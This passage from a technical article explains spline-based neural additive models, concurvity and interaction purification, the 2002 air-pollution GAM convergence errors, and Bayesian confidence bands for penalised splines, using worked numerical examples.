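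The analyst still has to choose λ. One way is cross-validation, which leaves out observations and picks the λ for which a model fitted to the rest predicts them best. Another is to treat λ as describing how wiggly curves are likely to be, and to pick the value for which curves drawn at random using that value would, on average, make the data most probable. According to Wood, the most common form of cross-validation penalises overfitting only weakly, so it occasionally produces curves that are too wiggly.

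Neither method can remove a feature from the model, because the penalty on a straight line is zero however large λ is. So mgcv has a variant that adds a small penalty on straight lines, which can shrink the whole curve to zero.

### Centring and the meaning of a height

Centring prevents constants from being shifted between the curves, but it also changes what a coefficient means. Wood subtracts each basis function's average over the data, then drops one of the functions. One must be dropped because the tent functions add up to 1 at every x, so after the subtraction they add up to 0, and adding the same number to all their coefficients would not change the curve. Wood says that building the constraint into the coefficients "muddies this neat interpretability a little".

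Even a correctly centred height depends on the mix of cases in the sample. Suppose the example had 60 observations at x = 0 and 15 at each of the other values, with the same three averages. The overall average would be 9.75, and the centred heights would be −0.25, 0.35 and 0.65. The effect of x would be unchanged, with slopes of 0.6 and 0.3. Comparisons between the curves of two hospitals or two years should therefore use the differences between points on each curve, since the heights also reflect the mix of cases.

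### The structural neural additive model

The SNAM of Luber and colleagues puts these splines into a neural network. For each record, the layer for median income finds the knots on either side of the income value and evaluates every basis function at that value. An intermediate layer subtracts each basis function's running average, which centres the curve. A linear layer then computes a weighted sum of the results, using weights learned by gradient descent, as in a NAM.

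Luber and colleagues use a cubic spline whose weights correspond to heights at the knots, so the difference between two weights is the difference between two heights on the curve. They describe subtracting averages but not dropping a basis function. If they did only what they describe, each feature would have one direction in which its weights could change without affecting any prediction, and software that inverts the information matrix would have to remove that direction first.

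Calculating gradients through a cubic spline layer is relatively slow. The faster version therefore uses bumps with a single formula, the Silverman kernel:

K(u) = ½ · exp(−|u|/√2) · sin(|u|/√2 + π/4), with u = (x − d)/σ

The bump is centred at d, and σ sets its width. It is about 0.35 high in the middle, falls to zero at 3.3σ from the centre, and dips slightly below zero after that. Smoothing splines in effect average nearby observations with weights shaped like this kernel. In this version, each of the model's weights scales a local bump, as with B-splines, so it isn't a height. The model also loses the spline's built-in control of smoothness and its straight-line continuation beyond the data. In exchange, the gradients are simple, and training can adjust the centre and width of each bump.

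Knots can be learnable in the cubic version too. Training then uses gradients from backpropagation to move them to where the curve needs to bend. This may push one knot past another, so the program sorts them before each pass. The spline formula divides by the distance h between neighbouring knots, so it is undefined when two of them coincide. Luber and colleagues therefore add a penalty equal to the sum of 1/h. A pair's contribution to the penalty rises from 1 when the knots are one unit apart to 100 when they are 0.01 apart.

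*From Uniform to Learned Knots* (Kumar, Thielmann and colleagues, 2026), co-written by two of the SNAM's three creators, describes the direct optimisation of knots as numerically fragile because neighbouring knots may collide. Its method has the network learn the widths of the intervals between knots instead. A softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that sum to 1, produces the widths, and adding them up from left to right gives the knots. The knots are always in order without sorting, and never closer together than a set minimum. The team also found that the knots hardly moved if their learning rate was too small, so a model with learnable knots may in practice keep the knots it started with. Learnable knots also complicate hypothesis tests.

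For latitude and longitude, the SNAM uses a tensor product, which multiplies each basis function of one feature by each basis function of the other:

f(x_1, x_2) = Σ_l Σ_r B_l(x_1) B_r(x_2) β_{lr}

With tents, β_{lr} is the height of the surface where two grid lines cross, and the height in the middle of a grid cell is the average of the heights at its four corners. Ten functions in each direction require 100 coefficients, and each additional feature multiplies that number by ten, so the method needs a lot of computation beyond two or three features. Wood describes the surface as a curve in one feature whose coefficients vary smoothly with the other. He penalises wiggliness separately in each direction so that changing the units of one feature does not alter the result.

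The classical package estimates λ from the data. For the housing data, Luber and colleagues chose the penalties and the number of basis functions by trying a few configurations on a single training set. This is common in machine learning, but it makes the smoothness of the curves, and any band around them, depend partly on the analyst's judgement.

### Accuracy on four datasets

Luber and colleagues compared the SNAM with other models on California Housing, 1,338 medical insurance bills, credit card fraud, and the FICO data about credit risk. They used five-fold cross-validation, in which they split the records into five parts, tested a model on each part after training it on the other four, and averaged the results. The table shows root mean squared error in standard deviations of the outcome for housing and insurance (lower is better), and AUC for fraud and FICO (higher is better).

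| Model | Parameters | Housing (error) | Insurance (error) | Fraud (AUC) | FICO (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAM | under 2,400 | 0.396 | 0.487 | 0.948 | 0.782 |
| Fast SNAM | under 9,600 | 0.390 | 0.482 | 0.968 | 0.788 |
| NAM | over 500,000 | 0.483 | 0.497 | 0.904 | 0.799 |
| NAM with units for jumps | over 500,000 | 0.510 | 0.499 | 0.913 | 0.790 |
| EBM | not given | 0.441 | 0.384 | 0.954 | 0.727 |
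| XGBoost | not given | 0.403 | 0.427 | 0.961 | 0.714 |
| Unrestricted network | over 90,000 | 0.433 | 0.425 | 0.942 | 0.795 |

Luber and colleagues write that SNAMs outperform NAMs on housing, FICO and insurance. But in their FICO results, the better NAM scored 0.799 and the two SNAMs scored 0.782 and 0.788. That gap is about as large as the variation between folds, so the result is best read as a tie. On insurance, the standard SNAM leads the NAM by 0.010, while the two models' results vary between folds by 0.039 and 0.028. This lead is too small to support their suggestion that having few parameters helps on small datasets, especially since the EBM did far better than either model. Apart from housing, the clearest gain is on fraud, which they leave out of their list.

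On housing, the SNAM's error is 18% below the NAM's, but the SNAM could combine latitude and longitude and the NAM could not. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) helps to separate the effect of interactions from that of the kind of model, because it reports errors for the same kind of model with and without terms for pairs of features. On the housing data, adding pairs lowers the error of a NAM from 0.572 to 0.492, or by 14%, and that of an EBM from 0.559 to 0.492, or by 12%. These errors are on a different scale and the models included other pairs as well, so only the percentages can be compared, and only roughly. Refaeli and colleagues also added pairs to a NAM, which raised its accuracy from 86.2% to 88.9% on a version of the task with classes instead of prices. Interactions could thus account for most of the SNAM's lead. Luber and colleagues themselves attribute the lead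 to the spatial effect, but a NAM with a subnetwork for location would have been a better comparison.

The tree models also look weaker on FICO than they should. Luber and colleagues remark that every neural model clearly beat XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* reports an AUC of 0.793 for XGBoost and 0.799 for the EBM on the same data, against 0.714 and 0.727 in the SNAM benchmark. The data splits and the preparation differ, but the NAM scored 0.799 in both. A likelier reason is the settings, which allowed XGBoost to grow trees up to 25 levels deep. (Agarwal and colleagues used the FICO data to predict a numerical score, so their results cannot settle the matter.)

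For the SNAM's purpose, it is enough that a model with a few thousand parameters predicted about as well in the benchmark as one with several hundred thousand. The extra weights added little or no accuracy on these datasets.

### Reading the horizontal axis

Before training, Luber and colleagues applied quantile scaling, which spaces each feature's values by their rank among the observations. Equal steps along the axis then represent equal numbers of areas rather than equal amounts of money. They describe this as a slight restriction on interpreting the curves, but it can be a large one for slopes.

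Suppose the values 0, 1 and 2 in the small example were scaled versions of incomes of 20,000, 35,000 and 100,000 dollars. On the scaled axis, the slope halves from 0.6 to 0.3. In dollars, the first step adds 0.6 over 15,000, or 0.04 per thousand, while the second adds 0.3 over 65,000, or less than 0.005 per thousand. The effect of an extra dollar is therefore nearly nine times smaller in the second interval. Scaling does not change the curve's heights or whether it rises or falls, and an analyst can relabel the axis with the original values. But the smoothing penalty was applied on the scaled axis, so a curve that is smooth there may bend abruptly in dollars.

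### The price of few parameters

A spline with few knots cannot follow a jump. If an effect jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1.5 and the nearest knots are at 1 and 2, the tents can only add up to a straight line between those knots. With observations spread evenly around the jump, the curve is off by about 0.5 just to either side of it. More knots help only if the penalty is weak, because the penalty on bending is largest for a jump. The splines of Chang and colleagues smoothed away the drop at a PFratio of 332 in this way.

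The SNAM's remedy is learnable knots, which let it fit a jagged function in an illustration by Luber and colleagues. But to fit a near-vertical step, the model needs two knots very close together, and the distance penalty discourages this. Knots at 1.49 and 1.51 would add 50 to the penalty. The weight the analyst gives the penalty therefore affects how sharp a jump the model can represent. Wood describes another remedy, an adaptive smoother, whose penalty varies along the curve so that the curve can be stiff in one region and flexible in another. Three standard types of spline gave very similar curves on the acceleration data, but Wood warns that an adaptive one can look very different.

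The choice among smooth bases matters little for a single feature if there are enough knots and a sensible penalty. Whether the analyst assumes smoothness at all, and how flexible the basis is, matter much more. Kumar and colleagues compared several ways of placing knots, along with simpler ways of preparing the features, in 5,250 training runs on 25 datasets. They fed the basis functions into ordinary networks, so the results apply only loosely to additive models. No placement was best in every case. In regression tasks, B-splines with fixed knots did best when each feature had seven basis functions, while other splines did better with 15 or 30. Learnable knots were stable to train but could take much longer.

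Having fewer parameters does not always make them easier to interpret either. The models in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* use the same formula as a spline, Σ B_k(x)β_k, but a network learns 100 basis functions that all the features share. On the FICO data, such a model has about 68,000 parameters, compared with 262,000 for a NAM. Each weight multiplies a learned curve of no particular shape, so the weight has no clear meaning by itself. Yet when the researchers trained 100 models of each kind on the same housing data with different random seeds, the feature curves diverged much less with the shared basis than in the NAMs, especially where there were few observations.

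## Checking that the effects can be told apart

A coefficient can have a clear meaning even when the data don't determine its value. Suppose an analyst predicts house prices from floor area in both square feet and square metres. Each coefficient has its usual meaning, the change in the predicted price for one more unit while the other feature stays fixed. But no house has more square feet and the same number of square metres, so the data determine only the combined effect. The analyst could assign all of that effect to either feature, or give one a huge positive coefficient and the other a huge negative one, without changing any predicted price.

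Different sets of curves can produce the same predictions, in spline models as much as in NAMs. This is more serious than many settings of a NAM's weights producing the same curve, which does little harm because people interpret the curves and not the weights.

### Constants and interactions

Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, describe several ways different curves can add up to the same predictions. The simplest is to move a constant from one curve to another, which centring already rules out.

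Terms for pairs of features add more ways to write the same model. Suppose houses cost 100,000 dollars more in areas that are both coastal and urban, but neither property affects the price on its own. The table shows three ways to write this as a model, in thousands of dollars.

| Version | Intercept | Coastal | Urban | Joint term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | +100 if both |
| B | 0 | +100 if coastal | +100 if urban | −100 if at least one |
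| C | 25 | +25 if coastal, −25 if not | +25 if urban, −25 if not | +25 if both or neither, −25 if only one |

All three versions predict a premium of 100,000 dollars for areas that are both coastal and urban, and 0 for all others. But a reader who saw only the plot for the coast would conclude from version A that the coast has no effect of its own, and from version B that it adds 100,000 dollars. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) make the same point with logical AND and OR in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*. The two look like different interactions, but they have the same main effects and differ only in a constant and in the sign of the interaction that remains.

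Their remedy, purification, counts as an interaction only what the single-feature curves cannot account for. The joint term can be pictured as a grid, with a row for each value of one feature and a column for each value of the other. The program subtracts each row's average from every cell in the row and adds it to the row feature's curve at that value. It does the same with the columns, and repeats both steps until every row and column averages zero. Finally, it moves the average of each curve into the intercept. The predictions never change, because whatever is subtracted from one term is added to another. If the four kinds of area are equally common, the result is Version C.

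The averages weight each cell of the grid by how common it is, so the purified effects depend on the mix of cases. In version C, urban areas are 50,000 dollars above other areas on average. If only a tenth of areas were coastal, and half of both coastal and inland areas were urban, the difference would be 10,000 dollars. Both figures are correct averages of the same function over different populations. Lengerich and colleagues tried weighting the cells equally, by observed frequency, and by a mixture of the two, and found that the choice sometimes changed the purified effects dramatically. An analyst who reports a main effect alongside an interaction should state which population the main effect is averaged over.

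In a boosted-tree model of the California data, the joint term for latitude and longitude initially assigned the highest property prices to locations in the Pacific Ocean. This came from the influence of the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas, and purification removed it. Lengerich and colleagues also examined a model of deaths in intensive care that fits its single-feature curves first to keep main effects out of the joint terms. Purification still changed its curve for blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory measure involved in many interactions. Some purified curves were rougher than the originals because the joint terms had been hiding noise.

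Whether a model needs an interaction term also depends on the scale of the outcome. The product of two features needs a joint term, but its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, so a logarithmic link can remove the interaction.

### Concurvity

Versions A, B and C describe the same function, so they give the same prediction for every possible area, and a sensible rule can settle which one to use. The problem is harder when features are correlated in the data, because the competing functions are different. In California, areas with more households also have more bedrooms in total. A model that assigns the effect to households and one that assigns it to bedrooms may fit about equally well, but their predictions would differ for an area with many bedrooms and few households. The data contain few such areas, so they provide little evidence about which model is right.

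This is concurvity. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, give a formal definition, which is slightly simpler for centred curves. There is perfect concurvity if the model's class of functions contains g_1, …, g_p, each averaging zero over the data and not all zero, such that

g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + … + g_p(x_p) = 0

for every record. The analyst can then add any multiple of g_1 to the first curve, the same multiple of g_2 to the second, and so on, without changing any fitted value. The new curves are still centred, so centring does not help. Usually the sum is only close to zero, which means that some function of one feature is approximately a sum of functions of the others. The data can then distinguish between the competing sets of curves, but only weakly.

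Whether features show concurvity depends on which functions the model may use. Siems and colleagues give the example of a feature Z that follows a bell curve around zero and a second feature equal to |Z|. The two are uncorrelated, so a linear model can separate their effects. A model with flexible curves can turn Z into |Z|, so its fit does not show which of the two features drives the outcome. More flexible curves can therefore make concurvity worse, and Zhang and colleagues expect it to be worse in NAMs than in splines.

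For straight lines, we can calculate exactly how much information is lost. Take two features, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation ρ. There are n records, and the noise has variance σ². The Fisher information matrix for the two coefficients has n/σ² on the diagonal and ρn/σ² in the other two places. Inverting it gives each coefficient the variance

(σ²/n) · 1/(1 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.95, the last factor is 1/(1 − 0.9025), or about 10.3, so the standard error grows by the square root of 10.3, or about 3.2 times. With 100 records and a noise variance of 1, it rises from 0.10 to 0.32. The analyst would need more than 1,000 records to bring it back to 0.10.

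The uncertainty is almost entirely about how to divide the effect between the two features. The standard error is 0.10 for the sum of the coefficients and 0.63 for their difference. If both true coefficients are 0.5, one sample might yield 0.8 and 0.2 and the next 0.3 and 0.7. Correctly calculated intervals for the separate coefficients would be wide enough to show this uncertainty, but a plot of the two fitted lines doesn't show it. If ρ is exactly 1, as with the two measures of floor area, the matrix has no inverse and no amount of data will separate the coefficients.

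### Equal accuracy from different features

Zhang and colleagues show what this can do to a NAM. They simulated data from a recipe published by Kovács in 2022, with seven features. Three of them, X1, X2 and X3, are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and the recipe builds the other four from these. X5, for example, is X3² plus a little noise. The outcome is

Y = 2·X1² + X5³ + 2·sin(X6) + noise

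so only X1, X5 and X6 enter the formula directly. But X5 is nearly X3², which makes X5³ nearly X3⁶, and a flexible curve for X3 can do almost the same job.

They trained NAMs on different sets of features, with five random starts each. The average test error was 0.528 with X1, X5 and X6, and 0.539 with X3 in place of X5. This gap is no larger than the variation between starts, which was about 0.01. Noise alone accounts for an error of 0.5. From the first model's plots, a reader would conclude that X5 matters, but from the second's, they would give its role to X3. A NAM with all seven features had an error of 0.521, slightly lower than the model with the right three, so picking the most accurate model would not have revealed the formula.

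The concurvity in this experiment is only approximate, and a much larger sample would favour X5. But real datasets have a fixed size, and their analysts don't know the formula.

### A penalty on correlated curves

Siems and colleagues proposed removing the ambiguity during training. They add a penalty to the prediction error, equal to λ times the average of

|Corr(f_i(x_i), f_j(x_j))|

over all pairs of features, where Corr is the correlation between two features' contributions across the records. If all these correlations are zero, no curve can be a sum of the others, so there is no concurvity among the functions that remain. The method works with any additive model that learns by gradient descent.

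They tested the penalty on an outcome equal to X1, with a second feature X2 that plays no role. When the features were independent, the penalty changed almost nothing. When X2 was an exact copy of X1, NAMs without the penalty used both features, while NAMs with it used only one, sometimes X1 and sometimes X2. At a correlation of 0.9, the penalised NAMs used X1 more often.

On the California data, Siems and colleagues trained 60 NAMs with the penalty and 60 without it. In the models without it, the contributions of households and population largely cancelled each other out. The penalty made both curves small but barely changed the curve for median income, which is mostly uncorrelated with the other features. It also made the importance of each feature vary less between random starts, but raised the test error from about 0.58 to 0.64. Latitude and longitude were each important in some of the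 penalized models and unimportant in the rest, because the penalty encouraged each model to select one of the two.

Zhang and colleagues object that such a selection is arbitrary. If two features are identical, the data give no reason to prefer either, so a model that uses only one makes the evidence look clearer than it is. They also object that uncorrelated contributions can still depend on each other. They trained NAMs on the function min(x1, x2) − 0.1·x1 − 0.1·x2, with a correlation of 0.9 between the features. Strengthening the penalty reduced the correlation between the two contributions but left a nonlinear relation, so it was still hard to say what each feature contributed. In the experiment with Z and |Z|, Siems and colleagues also found that one penalised contribution was roughly the absolute value of the other. Zhang and colleagues suggest penalising a measure that also detects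 nonlinear dependence.

The penalty can also push a model away from the truth. If the price rises linearly with two features whose correlation is 0.9, their true contributions also have a correlation of 0.9, and a model can only reduce it by misstating at least one of them. The average correlation over pairs can also be low when concurvity is severe. If one feature is the sum of ten independent features with equal variances, concurvity is perfect, but the correlation between the sum and each of the ten is only 0.32, and the average over all 55 pairs is below 0.06. The values that Siems and colleagues report for the California data, around 0.2 without the penalty and 0.05 with it, therefore cannot rule out serious concurvity.

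*Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) instead measures a feature's "residual effect", which is what remains of its curve after subtracting everything the other features can reproduce. Concurvity does not affect this residual, because the ambiguous part of a curve is, by definition, a part that the other features can reproduce. However, the subtraction also removes any real effect of the feature that the others can reproduce.

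### Diagnosing it and reporting the result

The mgcv package measures concurvity after fitting. It splits the curve f of each feature into a part g that the other terms could reproduce and a remainder, then divides the squared size of g by the squared size of f. According to RDocumentation, there is a problem if g makes up a large part of f. For the two straight lines above, the index is ρ², or 0.9025, and the variance grows by a factor of 1/(1 − index). An index of 0.5 doubles the variance, and an index of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. For penalised curves, this formula is only a rough guide.

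The package reports three versions of the index:

- "Worst" is the largest value that any curve built from the feature's basis functions could have, whatever the outcomes were, so it is pessimistic.
- "Observed" uses the curve that the model actually fitted, and may be too optimistic.
- "Estimate" compares the two sets of basis functions as a whole, which avoids both faults but is harder to interpret.

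These measures can differ a great deal. In a question about *mgcv* on the R-help mailing list, a user reported extremely high "worst" values alongside much lower "estimate" values, and noted that many people act on "worst". An analyst can also compare each term with the rest of the model, which would expose the feature that is a sum of ten others, or compare terms in pairs to look for features that overlap. R Documentation's *GAM concurvity measures* warns that trouble is common in models that contain a smooth function of location and features that themselves vary smoothly in space. Ramsay, Burnett and Krewski (2003), in *Exploring bias in a generalized additive model for spatial air pollution data*, recommend caution with such models for the same reason. Models of Californian house prices often have this structure, since incomes also vary from place to place.

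A common response is to drop a feature. *Analysis of influencing factors on soil Zn content using generalized additive model* fitted curves for location and several soil properties. Two measures of potassium had "worst" values of 0.64 and 0.85 and "observed" values of 0.58 and 0.70, so the researchers removed one and refitted the model. Removing one makes the other's curve more stable, but that curve now includes whatever the two measures share. Readers should know about the removal, or they may mistake a joint effect of potassium for the effect of one form. Miller's help page *Visualise concurvity between terms in a GAM* suggests removing the feature as a test instead, to see whether the selection of the other terms is stable without it.

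Another test is to fit the same additive model by different procedures. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) did this with four procedures, including neural networks that produce smooth curves and trees that produce stepped ones, and the curves agreed closely. It concludes that if two procedures disagree where data are plentiful, at least one has not converged, except when features are strongly correlated, because equally good fits can then have different curves.

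When several models fit equally well, Zhang and colleagues recommend giving domain experts all of them instead of choosing one, since the experts may know which features make sense. A single model may be enough if the aim is only to automate a decision predictably, but a report meant to explain the process should show the competing curves and identify the features that can replace one another. It can still state those features' combined contribution with some confidence, as with the sum in the linear example.

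### The air-pollution studies

Even a single coefficient with a clear meaning can have the wrong value and standard error. Epidemiologists discovered this in 2002, in research that US regulators were about to use.

The studies asked whether more people die on days with more particles in the air. The largest, the National Morbidity, Mortality, and Air Pollution Study, covered the 90 largest US cities from 1987 to 1994. In simplified form, its model for each city was

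log(expected deaths) = α + β · PM10 + s_1(temperature) + s_2(time) + day of the week

PM10 is the concentration of particles less than 10 micrometres in diameter. The curves s_1 and s_2 account for the effects of weather, seasons and influenza epidemics, which could otherwise be mistaken for effects of pollution. The coefficient of interest, β, gives the percentage increase in deaths for each additional 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre. This increase is well under 1%, and pollution also varies with the weather and the seasons. In Pittsburgh, the correlation between PM10 and its best prediction from smooth functions of temperature and time was 0.60.

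Many researchers fitted such models with the gam function of S-Plus, a commercial statistics package. The function used backfitting, which cycles through the terms repeatedly, estimating each from what the others leave unexplained. By default, it stopped after ten cycles, or earlier if the measure of fit changed by less than 0.001.

Under concurvity, ten cycles may be far too few. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.95 and only the second has an effect, with a coefficient of 1. Starting from zero, the program first gives the irrelevant feature a coefficient of 0.95 because it is correlated with the other. Each further cycle removes only about a tenth of that coefficient's error, so after ten cycles it is still 0.38. By then, a cycle reduces the average squared error by only 0.003, so the fit has almost stopped improving even though the effect is still moving from one feature to the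 other.

Dominici, McDermott and colleagues (2002), in *On the Use of Generalized Additive Models in Time-Series Studies*, measured the error by simulating 1,000 series of deaths from a model of Pittsburgh in which pollution raised mortality by 0.51%. With the default settings, the program overestimated this effect by 36% on average. With far stricter settings (a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵ and up to 1,000 cycles), the bias fell to 7%. An ordinary regression with unpenalised splines had a bias of 2%. The bias under the default settings grew with concurvity and was proportionally larger for small effects.

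The standard errors had a separate fault. Dominici, McDermott and Hastie (2004), in *Improved Semi-Parametric Time Series Models of Air Pollution and Mortality*, explain it. In the simplest version of the model, with bell-shaped noise, the variance of the estimated β is

σ² / Σ (x_t − x̂_t)²

where x_t is the pollution on day t, and x̂_t is the pollution that the smooth functions of time and weather would predict for that day. Only the unpredictable part of pollution carries information about β. This is the factor 1/(1 − ρ²) again, with curves in place of a second straight line. To save computing time, gam replaced the curves with straight lines in this one calculation. A straight line cannot follow the seasons, so the program counted seasonal swings in pollution as independent evidence about β and reported standard errors that were too small.

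Two groups found this fault independently. One of them, Ramsay, Burnett and Krewski, warned that it would cause too many false positives in significance tests. Flanders, Klein and Tolbert (2005), in *A New Variance Estimator for Parameters of Semiparametric Generalized Additive Models*, put the shortfall at up to 50% and derived a correction. In simulations based on a year of emergency-room visits in Atlanta, the uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true value 89% to 93% of the time, and the corrected ones 94% to 96%. In a harder case, with only 50 time points and flexible curves, coverage was 71.6% before the correction and 94.4% after. For the real data on nitrogen dioxide and cardiovascular visits, the correction raised the standard error from 0.018 to 0.020.

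Dominici and colleagues reanalysed all 90 cities. The table shows the pooled increase in deaths per 10 micrograms of PM10.

| Method | Increase in deaths | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| gam, default settings (original) | 0.41% | 0.05 |
| gam, strict settings | 0.27% | 0.05 |
| Regression with unpenalised splines | 0.21% | 0.06 |
| The same, with a stiffer curve for time | 0.31% | 0.05 |

The estimate fell by a third, to 0.27%, once the program converged, and by about half, to 0.21%, with the other type of model. Both values are below the original estimate's 95% interval of 0.31% to 0.51% (1.96 standard errors on either side). That interval covered sampling variation, but not the error from stopping the program too early.

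The pooled standard error hardly changed, although the standard errors for individual cities had been too small. Samet, Dominici and colleagues (2002) explain in *New Problems for an Old Design* that the pooled analysis adds the uncertainty within cities to the variation between them. If it understates the uncertainty within cities, it attributes more of the scatter to real differences between cities, and the total stays about the same.

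The discovery came as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was finishing a review of the evidence on particles, and the time-series studies were a central part of that evidence. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to review its air-quality standards at least every five years. According to *Time-Series Studies of Particulate Matter* (Bell, Samet and Dominici, 2004), about 70% of the more than 80 studies of particles and mortality published since 1996 had used generalised additive models, probably with the default settings. The EPA delayed the review, identified nearly 40 key articles and asked their investigators to repeat the analyses with other methods. Special panels examined the results, and the Health Effects Institute published them with the panels' commentaries in *Revised Analyses of Time-Series Studies of Air Pollution and Health* (2003).

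The main conclusion, that deaths rise with pollution, held. In the 90-city study the probability of a positive effect remained close to 1, but the estimated number of deaths from short-term exposure was smaller. Samet and colleagues warned against declaring any one model correct and urged researchers to show how far their results depend on the choice of model. To do this, Dominici and colleagues' 2004 paper varied the flexibility of the curves for time and weather from a third of the usual amount to three times as much. As flexibility increased, the estimate fell and then levelled off. At the most flexible setting it was 0.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.35%.

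Luber and colleagues argue that a model with few, meaningful parameters supports inference that a plot cannot. The pollution coefficient has a clear meaning, yet for years its published values and standard errors misled readers, as a plot can. But researchers could check the model's results because they were numerical. They simulated deaths with a known effect, found that the intervals contained it too rarely, traced the problem to one approximation and replaced it with a correct formula. The formula needs little more than one extra fit, with pollution as the outcome, and Dominici and colleagues released it as a program called gam.exact.

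## Measuring the uncertainty of an effect

The corrected formula of Dominici and colleagues gives a standard error for one number, the pollution coefficient. A curve needs a standard error for its height at each value of the feature. For a spline, all of these standard errors come from the covariance matrix of its coefficients.

### From coefficients to a band

Miller, in *Model parameter uncertainty estimation approaches for generalized additive models*, describes the usual procedure for penalised splines, and Luber and colleagues adopt it for the SNAM. For an outcome with bell-shaped noise of variance σ², the steps are:

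1. Compute the information matrix F. Its entry for coefficients j and k is the sum of B_j · B_k over the observations, divided by σ².
2. Add the penalty λS/σ², where S is the matrix for which βᵀSβ equals the wiggliness of the curve.
3. Invert the result to get the covariance matrix V = (F + λS/σ²)⁻¹.
4. Draw many new sets of coefficients from N(β̂, V), a bell curve in several dimensions centred at the fitted coefficients β̂.
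5. Turn each draw into a curve by multiplying its coefficients by the basis functions and adding up.
6. At each value of x, take the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the curves' heights as the limits of the band.

The coefficients must be drawn jointly because their errors are correlated. Luber and colleagues note that separate intervals for each coefficient have poor coverage because they leave out the structure between the basis functions. For the same reason, the matrix must include every feature in the model. In the earlier example, where two features have a correlation of 0.95, inverting the full matrix gives a standard error of 0.32. Inverting only one feature's part of the matrix gives 0.10, which is too small because it leaves out the concurvity.

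In the small example with 30 observations at each of x = 0, 1 and 2, we can calculate the intervals without random draws. The noise variance is 1, and every observation lies at a knot, where only one tent is above zero. Without a penalty, F therefore has 30 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each height has a variance of 1/30. Centring subtracts the average of the three heights, which reduces each variance by a third, to 0.0222. The standard error of each centred height is the square root of this, 0.149, so the 95% intervals extend 0.29 to either side of the estimates −0.5, 0.1 and 0.4.

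At x = 0.5 the standard error is 0.075, half as large, even though there are no observations there. The model assumes a straight line between the knots, so the height at 0.5 is the average of two estimated heights, whose errors partly cancel. The band would be just as narrow if the true curve had a large bump at 0.5.

The covariance matrix also gives intervals for slopes, which a band doesn't show. The estimated curve rises by 0.6 from 0 to 1, with an interval from 0.09 to 1.11, and by 0.3 from 1 to 2, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.81. The data therefore don't establish that the first rise is twice as large as the second, or even that the true curve rises from 1 to 2.

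Random draws are more useful when the quantity of interest is a complicated function of the coefficients. Miller estimates that a survey area holds about 2,620 sperm whales by adding up the predictions of a model with a logarithmic link over a grid. The standard error is 345 with a standard approximation formula and 393 with 200 draws. Part of the difference comes from the link, which stretches high values more than low ones.

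### Why a penalised curve is biased

Without a penalty, the three estimates would be right on average over repeated samples. A penalty pulls them towards a straight line in every sample, so their errors no longer average to zero. An interval that allows only for sampling variation is therefore too narrow.

Suppose a model has a single unknown coefficient β, and 30 observations each equal β plus noise with variance 1. The analyst adds a penalty of 10β² to the sum of squared errors. The estimate that minimizes this total is the sum of the observations divided by 40, which is 0.75 times their average. The average has a variance of 1/30, so the sampling variance of the estimate is 0.75²/30 = 0.01875. The bias is −0.25β. If β is 0.4, the estimates average 0.3 over many repetitions of the study.

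The size of the bias depends on β, which is unknown. But choosing a penalty of 10β² amounts to assuming, before seeing the data, that β comes from a bell curve around zero with variance 1/10. Under this assumption the average of β² is 0.1, and the expected squared bias is 0.0625 · 0.1 = 0.00625. Adding the two parts gives

0.01875 + 0.00625 = 0.025 = 1/(30 + 10)

This is the variance from the procedure above, the inverse of the sum of the data's information and the penalty. Statisticians call it the Bayesian or posterior variance because it combines the data with the prior assumption. It accounts for both the scatter of the estimate and its likely bias, so adding the penalty in step 2 does more than make the matrix easier to invert.

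The resulting interval extends 0.31 to either side of the estimate. It contains the true value in 98% of samples if β is 0 and in 95% if β is 0.32, a typical size under the assumption behind the penalty. If β is 1, coverage falls to 67% because the penalty pulls the estimate down by 0.25. The interval has 95% coverage only on average over the values of β that are plausible under that assumption.

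Refitting the model to resampled data does not solve the problem. Every refit would shrink its estimate by a quarter, so the refits would differ only through sampling variation. Their spread would give a standard error of 0.137 instead of 0.158. Miller similarly warns that simple bootstraps, which draw records at random with replacement and refit the model each time, understate the uncertainty of penalised additive models because they ignore the prior assumption.

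In the three-knot example, the penalty with λ = 5 that halved the curve's bend also reduces the standard errors from 0.149 to 0.139 at the two ends and to 0.105 in the middle. The narrower band therefore depends partly on the assumption that sharp bends are unlikely.

### Coverage across the function

An interval that works on average over a distribution of plausible curves can also work for a real effect, which is a single fixed curve, because we can average over the many points on that curve instead.

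Wahba (2016), in *Bayesian Confidence Intervals*, sets out the argument for a single smooth curve. The error at each observation point is the sum of a bias, which is the same in every sample, and a random part. The biases average zero over the points because the penalty does not change the overall level of the curve. In the three-knot example, if the true heights were −0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the biases with λ = 5 would be +0.025, −0.05 and +0.025. The error at a randomly picked point therefore averages zero, and its variance is the average squared bias plus the average sampling variance.

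If λ is close to the value that minimises the average squared error, that error is close to the average Bayesian variance. Bias is also a modest part of it, so the combined error from bias and noise still roughly follows a bell curve. An interval extending 1.96 Bayesian standard errors on either side of the estimate then contains the true height at about 95% of the points, a measure called across-the-function coverage. For cubic smoothing splines, the theory in Wahba's notes gives an average squared error between 84% and 100% of the average Bayesian variance, which would mean average coverage between 95% and 97%.

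Wahba credits Nychka with strengthening the argument in 1988. Nychka later proved, in *The Average Posterior Variance of a Smoothing Spline and a Consistent Estimate*, that the estimated average variance converges to a quantity proportional to the expected average squared error. The result requires a good choice of λ, but the true curve need not look like a draw from the prior.

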